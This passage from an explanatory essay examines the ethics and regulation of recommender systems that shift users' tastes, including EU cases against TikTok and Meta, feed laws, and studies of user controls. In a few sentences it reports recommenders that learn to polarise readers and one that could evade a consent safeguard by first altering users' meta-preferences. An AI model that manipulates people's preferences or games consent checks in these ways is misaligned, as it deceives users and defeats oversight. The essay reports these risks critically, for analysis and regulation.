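The opposing side can accept that influence is unavoidable and still object to treating somebody's tastes as a thing to adjust. People influence their friends all the time, but most would be angry to learn that a friend had spent a year steering them towards new opinions, even good ones. Schools also shape tastes, but they teach children, publish their curriculum, and answer to parents and voters. A feed changes adults' tastes privately, one person at a time, usually for a company that profits from the result.

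Writers disagree about what makes such influence manipulative. Brown describes an account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum in which manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities, so that they make decisions they can't recognise as their own. Ashton and Franklin define it as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission, which can happen even when the person knows how it works. A platform could partly avoid manipulation under the first account by being open about its influence, but under the second it would also need the user's agreement.

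Paternalism is a separate objection, because it applies even when the platform is honest and right about what is good for people. If Diana says she wants to stay on the couch, a trainer that overrules her gives her judgement less weight than its own prediction that she will be grateful. Her gratitude afterwards can't settle whether overruling her was justified, since Bob is also grateful after his conversion.

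This side has the stronger argument about permission, though I would not say the same about outcomes. Its weakness is that it gives little guidance for everyday ranking. A platform has to put something at the top of the feed before it can ask anyone's permission, and people's answers about their future tastes depend partly on how the platform asks.

### What would make a nudge legitimate

The two sides are closer on conditions than on principles. Their arguments imply roughly the following:

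| Condition | Those who would shape tastes well | Those who object to unchosen tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The platform publishes the direction in which it leads people, and its reasons | The platform also tells each person, before the change |
| Consent | Joining a service with a stated aim is enough, as with a fitness app | The person agrees to the particular change |
| Reversal | The person can leave or choose another aim | The person can also undo what the system has learned about her |

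Kanwal and Tran would also limit the content of the change. They want people to endorse their new preferences on reflection and base them on sound information, and they propose bounded influence as a further safeguard. They could reject Martin's outrage if it depended on false stories, even though he had agreed to it. Someone who cares only about permission would say that an informed Martin is entitled to his outrage unless it harms the people he is angry at.

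Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content. Asking about every clip would be too disruptive, but a platform could ask once about a longer period of recommendations, such as a month with more documentaries. Such a system would need far better predictions of preference shifts than anyone has today. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender could get around this safeguard by changing a user's meta-preferences first and then obtaining her honest consent.

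It is hard to agree to acquire a taste you have never had. Nora, for example, can't know in advance what loving documentaries would be like. Brown argues that people making big decisions, such as whether to have a child, can learn from the experience of similar people. A platform could apply the same idea by telling Nora how people like her felt about such a programme six months later, and whether they regretted the time they spent on it.

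Explanations matter for the same reason. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives. But she may be seeing the posts because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslims. An explanation like "Users like you watched this" wouldn't have helped her, because she needed to know how those users were like her.

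Giving users more control can make discoveries rarer. House would probably not have asked for a sapphic playlist. Brown suggests that a recommender show people the pattern it has detected and let them choose whether to see more. People could then still discover something unexpected, and the system would not act on the pattern without their permission.

Reversal is the hardest condition to meet. A platform can't restore a user's earlier tastes by restoring an old feed and deleting the viewing history. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching off X's algorithm barely changed attitudes. Some changes also leave people with no wish to reverse them. Diana will be tired again tomorrow and can tell the trainer to stop, but Bob, once converted, has no reason to press the button. Asking people before a change begins is therefore more important when they are less likely to want to go back.

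## Laws and user controls on preference shaping

None of the main laws on recommenders prohibits platforms from changing adults' tastes. Most deal with app design, company disclosures or children's feeds. They usually cover a slow shift in preferences caused by a ranking objective only if it also does another kind of harm. The most direct challenge to a ranking objective so far is a preliminary finding that the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued against TikTok on 6 November 2026.

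### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. A platform can do this without revealing the time horizon its ranker optimizes for. In the Choc-Kale model, a company could truthfully say it ranks by "how long you are likely to watch" whether it uses the ranker that shows Choc or the longer-horizon one that shows Kale.

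Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This version can't steer an individual viewer towards tastes that will keep her watching, but it could still rank items by overall popularity and show everyone whatever held other people's attention longest.

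A user's choice of feed also has to last. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed that isn't based on profiling, because Facebook and Instagram kept switching back to the profiled one. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the European Commission and European regulators should handle such questions, not national courts.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess every year whether their recommenders contribute to "systemic risks", and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The listed risks include serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing and damage to elections, public debate and fundamental rights, but not changes in taste. A platform therefore has a risk to assess if its feed gives someone a love of crime videos that makes her seriously anxious, but almost certainly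 not if the feed replaces her interest in cooking with an interest in travel, even if that change raised the ranker's score on its objective.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission's first cases on addictive design mostly concerned app features. Its February press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram.

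Features such as autoplay make a feed more moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms. Removing autoplay would probably shorten people's sessions, but it wouldn't change how the ranker is rewarded.

The November finding is about TikTok's ranking, and officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). The Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, and that this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such video may be harmless, but officials say that hundreds in a row can damage someone's mental health.

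This is close to the feedback loop that Dean and Morgenstern studied, but the Commission doesn't have to show that anyone's tastes changed, only that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk of harm from repetition. That risk applies equally to teenagers who have come to love the videos and those who hate them but can't stop watching.

According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the European Commission wants TikTok to change what its ranker learns from by relying more on explicit preferences and no longer using viewing time as a signal. It also wants TikTok to make user controls easier to use and to test the algorithm regularly.

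Dropping "viewing time as a signal" could mean that TikTok stops using it to infer what someone likes, or that it stops rewarding the ranker for increasing it. With only the first change, the ranker would still be rewarded for longer viewing and would use other data to predict what keeps people watching. The second change would remove that reward, but a ranker rewarded for likes or return visits could still increase them by changing people's tastes. Relying on explicit preferences wouldn't prevent this either, since a feed can change those too.

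TikTok rejects both sets of findings, calling the February ones a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The company can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

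TikTok's own risk assessment shows how little a platform may reveal about such effects. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 version, in which TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" can affect wellbeing. TikTok rates the broad category of "Online Engagement Risks" as a whole, at medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard, dispersion, avoids showing similar videos in a row on themes that may become problematic with repetition, but TikTok doesn't state how much repetition it allows.

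TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removal of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok also reports how many people use its tools for controlling the feed, but not what effect the tools have.

### Two European bills

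Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that the TikTok case will produce meaningful reform only if binding design rules follow. The Commission has proposed two laws that would add such rules.

The KIDS Act, which it introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. It is unusual because it limits what a ranker can optimise. But if courts read "solely" literally, a platform could comply by giving a survey answer 1% of the weight and engagement the other 99%. The provision also doesn't apply to adults, and it wouldn't prevent a mixed objective from rewarding changes in taste.

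The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace an older directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations, but neither the European Parliament nor the Council has taken a position yet. Isola expected it to require companies to offer effective controls for turning off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which would again leave the ranking objective unchanged.

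In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the bill's bans on manipulative design but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. Her objection is especially serious for slow changes in preferences, since people are unlikely to switch something off if they haven't noticed its effect on them.

### The ban on manipulative AI

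The EU's AI Act has a ban that sounds closer to the subject. Article 5, in force since February 2025, prohibits certain AI systems if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
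- The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Parts of the law are well suited to gradual changes in preferences. Its recitals include harm that builds up over time, and regulators don't have to prove that the company meant to cause harm. The Commission also accepts, in its 2025 guidelines, that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anybody intending it. A real news recommender that learned to polarise its readers, as the simulated one did, would be an example.

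A regulator would find the decision and the harm much harder to prove. A preference shift may happen over thousands of clicks, none of which matters much, and someone who now enjoys different videos may make informed decisions as well as before. Martin's taste for outrage would meet the test only if a regulator could connect it to significant harm, such as a breakdown or violence against someone else. The DSA is easier for regulators to use because they need only show that a platform handled a risk badly. The Commission based its TikTok case on that law.

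### American feed laws and free speech

Several US states have tried to restrict personalised feeds for minors. California's 2024 law bars platforms from giving an "addictive feed" to users they know to be minors unless a parent consents. From 2027, platforms must also take steps to establish users' ages. New York passed a similar law the same year. The state's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after she finalises them.

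These laws roughly define an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or her device. Feeds of accounts she has chosen to follow are generally exempt. Because the definition depends on the data a ranker uses, it treats a ranker that optimises over ten seconds the same as one that optimises over ten months. The laws remove nearly all personalised steering, good and bad, for children whose parents refuse consent, but they do not change what the ranker optimises for when it serves everyone else.

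NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged such laws under the First Amendment, arguing that choosing which posts to show is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for feeds in which a platform applies its own standards for content. It did not decide whether the same applies to algorithms that respond only to how users behave. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let California's feed restriction stand for the time being, partly because whether a feed counts as speech may depend on how each platform's algorithm works.

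Under this distinction, a company has a weaker claim to protection if its ranker simply gives people whatever they respond to. A company that deliberately leads viewers to content it considers better looks more like a newspaper editor. American law may therefore give the strongest protection to open, intentional steering of taste.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have focused on the design of the apps. In a Los Angeles trial that eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) calls a landmark, plaintiffs accused technology companies of creating "addiction machines". In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood.

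The verdict shows that a jury can hold companies responsible for design. But a claim about preference shifts would be harder to separate from the content that Section 230 protects, because a ranker changes tastes through its choice of posts, while infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain. Settlements may not help much either, as Commission officials told Martin and other reporters that TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

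### China's rules on what feeds promote

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022. Providers must regularly review their models and data, and must not use models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and choose or delete the labels a platform uses to describe their interests. Services able to influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the government.

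The rules against addiction apply to the model itself, so regulators could in principle use them against a reward that makes people habitual users. From November 2024 to February 2025, the regulators ran a campaign that included action against "information cocoons", feeds that narrow what people see by repeating similar content.

The rules also require platforms to steer people in a particular direction. Providers must uphold "mainstream values", spread "positive energy", and prominently display content that fits these aims. "Higher-value content" here means content the government approves of. A state can therefore regulate the direction of recommendations as well as the method. Many people would not want it to, because a government that can widen people's interests by restricting narrow feeds can use the same powers to turn its citizens away from political criticism.

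### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia has proposed making platforms ask new and existing users over 16 whether their default feed should include personalised recommendations or show only the friends and creators they follow. The government released draft legislation on 8 September and said it would introduce a bill to Parliament before the end of the year (Prime Minister of Australia, *My Feed, My Way*, 2026). Companies that breached the draft's wider duty of care would face penalties of up to A$109.2 million.

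Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred personalised content to be off by default. The default matters because few people may want to opt out. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, only one in five said they would turn off personalised recommendations if they could, eNCA reports.

Opting out would stop a ranker from steering someone further, whatever its objective, but it wouldn't undo earlier changes. Like the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, Australians who opted out would keep following the accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to. Anyone who wanted help finding better content would also lose that help, because users can choose only between the platform's ranker and no ranker.

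### When an instruction conflicts with behaviour

On 13 October 2026, Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt that lets users add or remove interests in their personalised feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Meta says that a large language model interprets what people write and that recommendations can change within the same session. It also says that the system combines these instructions with its existing signals. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes this combination as the main difficulty. Users may not know when a later click will outweigh their request.

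Suppose, for example, that a viewer asks for fewer street-fight videos and the app responds by subtracting 0.30 from the score of each one. A typical fight clip that had scored 0.70 now scores 0.40 and ranks below a gardening clip at 0.50. Then a friend sends her several fight clips and she watches them to the end. The model's prediction for fight clips rises to 0.85, so they score 0.55 after the deduction and rank above the gardening clip again, even though she never withdrew her request.

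The Commission reports a similar problem at TikTok, where it found that viewing time takes priority over a user's choice to see less of a subject, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but then starts personalising them again based on new behaviour.

Trattner proposes that a pause or removal should last for a stated period unless the user changes it, even if she reads a related article in the meantime. The app could still adjust a softer request to "show less" based on her behaviour. This division seems sensible. Someone who wants fewer disaster videos this month may not want the app to apply that rule for ten years, but she should be the one to end it.

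Two studies measured how well YouTube's feedback buttons work and got very different results. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected data from 22,722 volunteers and compared the results with those of a group whose button did nothing. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick used bots that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" repeatedly removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page but had little effect on those shown beside a video.

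The studies counted unwanted videos differently, which may explain part of the gap. But people may also reject a video and then watch a similar one, which the bots never did, so the low figure is probably closer to ordinary use. Many people never press the button at all. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% didn't know it existed.

Written instructions may work better because they can be more precise. A test of Facebook's tools would have to follow the same users for weeks and include people whose behaviour conflicts with what they asked for. Even a control that worked perfectly would help only users who object to one of their own tastes.

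### What an auditor would need

Commission officials said that they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm" to assess TikTok. They relied on the company's internal records and on a review of about 20,000 videos, for which they brought in mental health specialists and system designers. That can be enough to show that a feed is repetitive. To show that a ranker has changed people's tastes, or gains by doing so, an auditor needs other evidence:

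| Evidence | What it would reveal | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The training objective, with its weights | Which responses the ranker gains from | The Commission and national regulators, who can demand explanations under the DSA; DSA auditors |
| The horizon, and the measures used to choose between versions | Whether changing a user now can pay off later | The same bodies, if they ask |
| Results from long-run holdout groups | How people on different rankers diverge over months | The same bodies; approved researchers can request existing results |
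| Repeated surveys of users' tastes | Whether tastes changed, or only behaviour | Anyone who can recruit users, or regulators if the platform has run them |

The second row includes the company's selection process because Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop can reward long-term changes even if each learner is myopic. An auditor who read only the training code could miss this. She would also need the results of past launch tests and the rule managers used to pick the winner.

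The DSA gives the widest access. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors the data they need. Under Article 40, regulators can require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

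Outside the EU, access is narrower. Chinese regulators can inspect algorithms, but independent researchers have no comparable right. In the United States, plaintiffs can obtain internal documents through lawsuits, usually years after the events. Australia's draft would require platforms to document their measures against harm and check that those measures keep working, which might give its regulator useful records.

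A right to see data doesn't help if the platform never collected it, and none of these laws explicitly requires a platform to keep some users on a different ranker for months and measure their tastes. *Better Feeds*, written by an expert group, proposes requiring platforms to run such experiments, called holdouts, for a year or longer and publish the results.

Platforms already know how to keep holdout groups, but a TikTok case shows the risk. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, TikTok withheld a change intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. Chase Nasca, who was in that group, died by suicide at 16 in February 2022 after watching a run of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026. A holdout for detecting preference shifts could give every group all known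 safety measures and include only adults who had agreed to take part.
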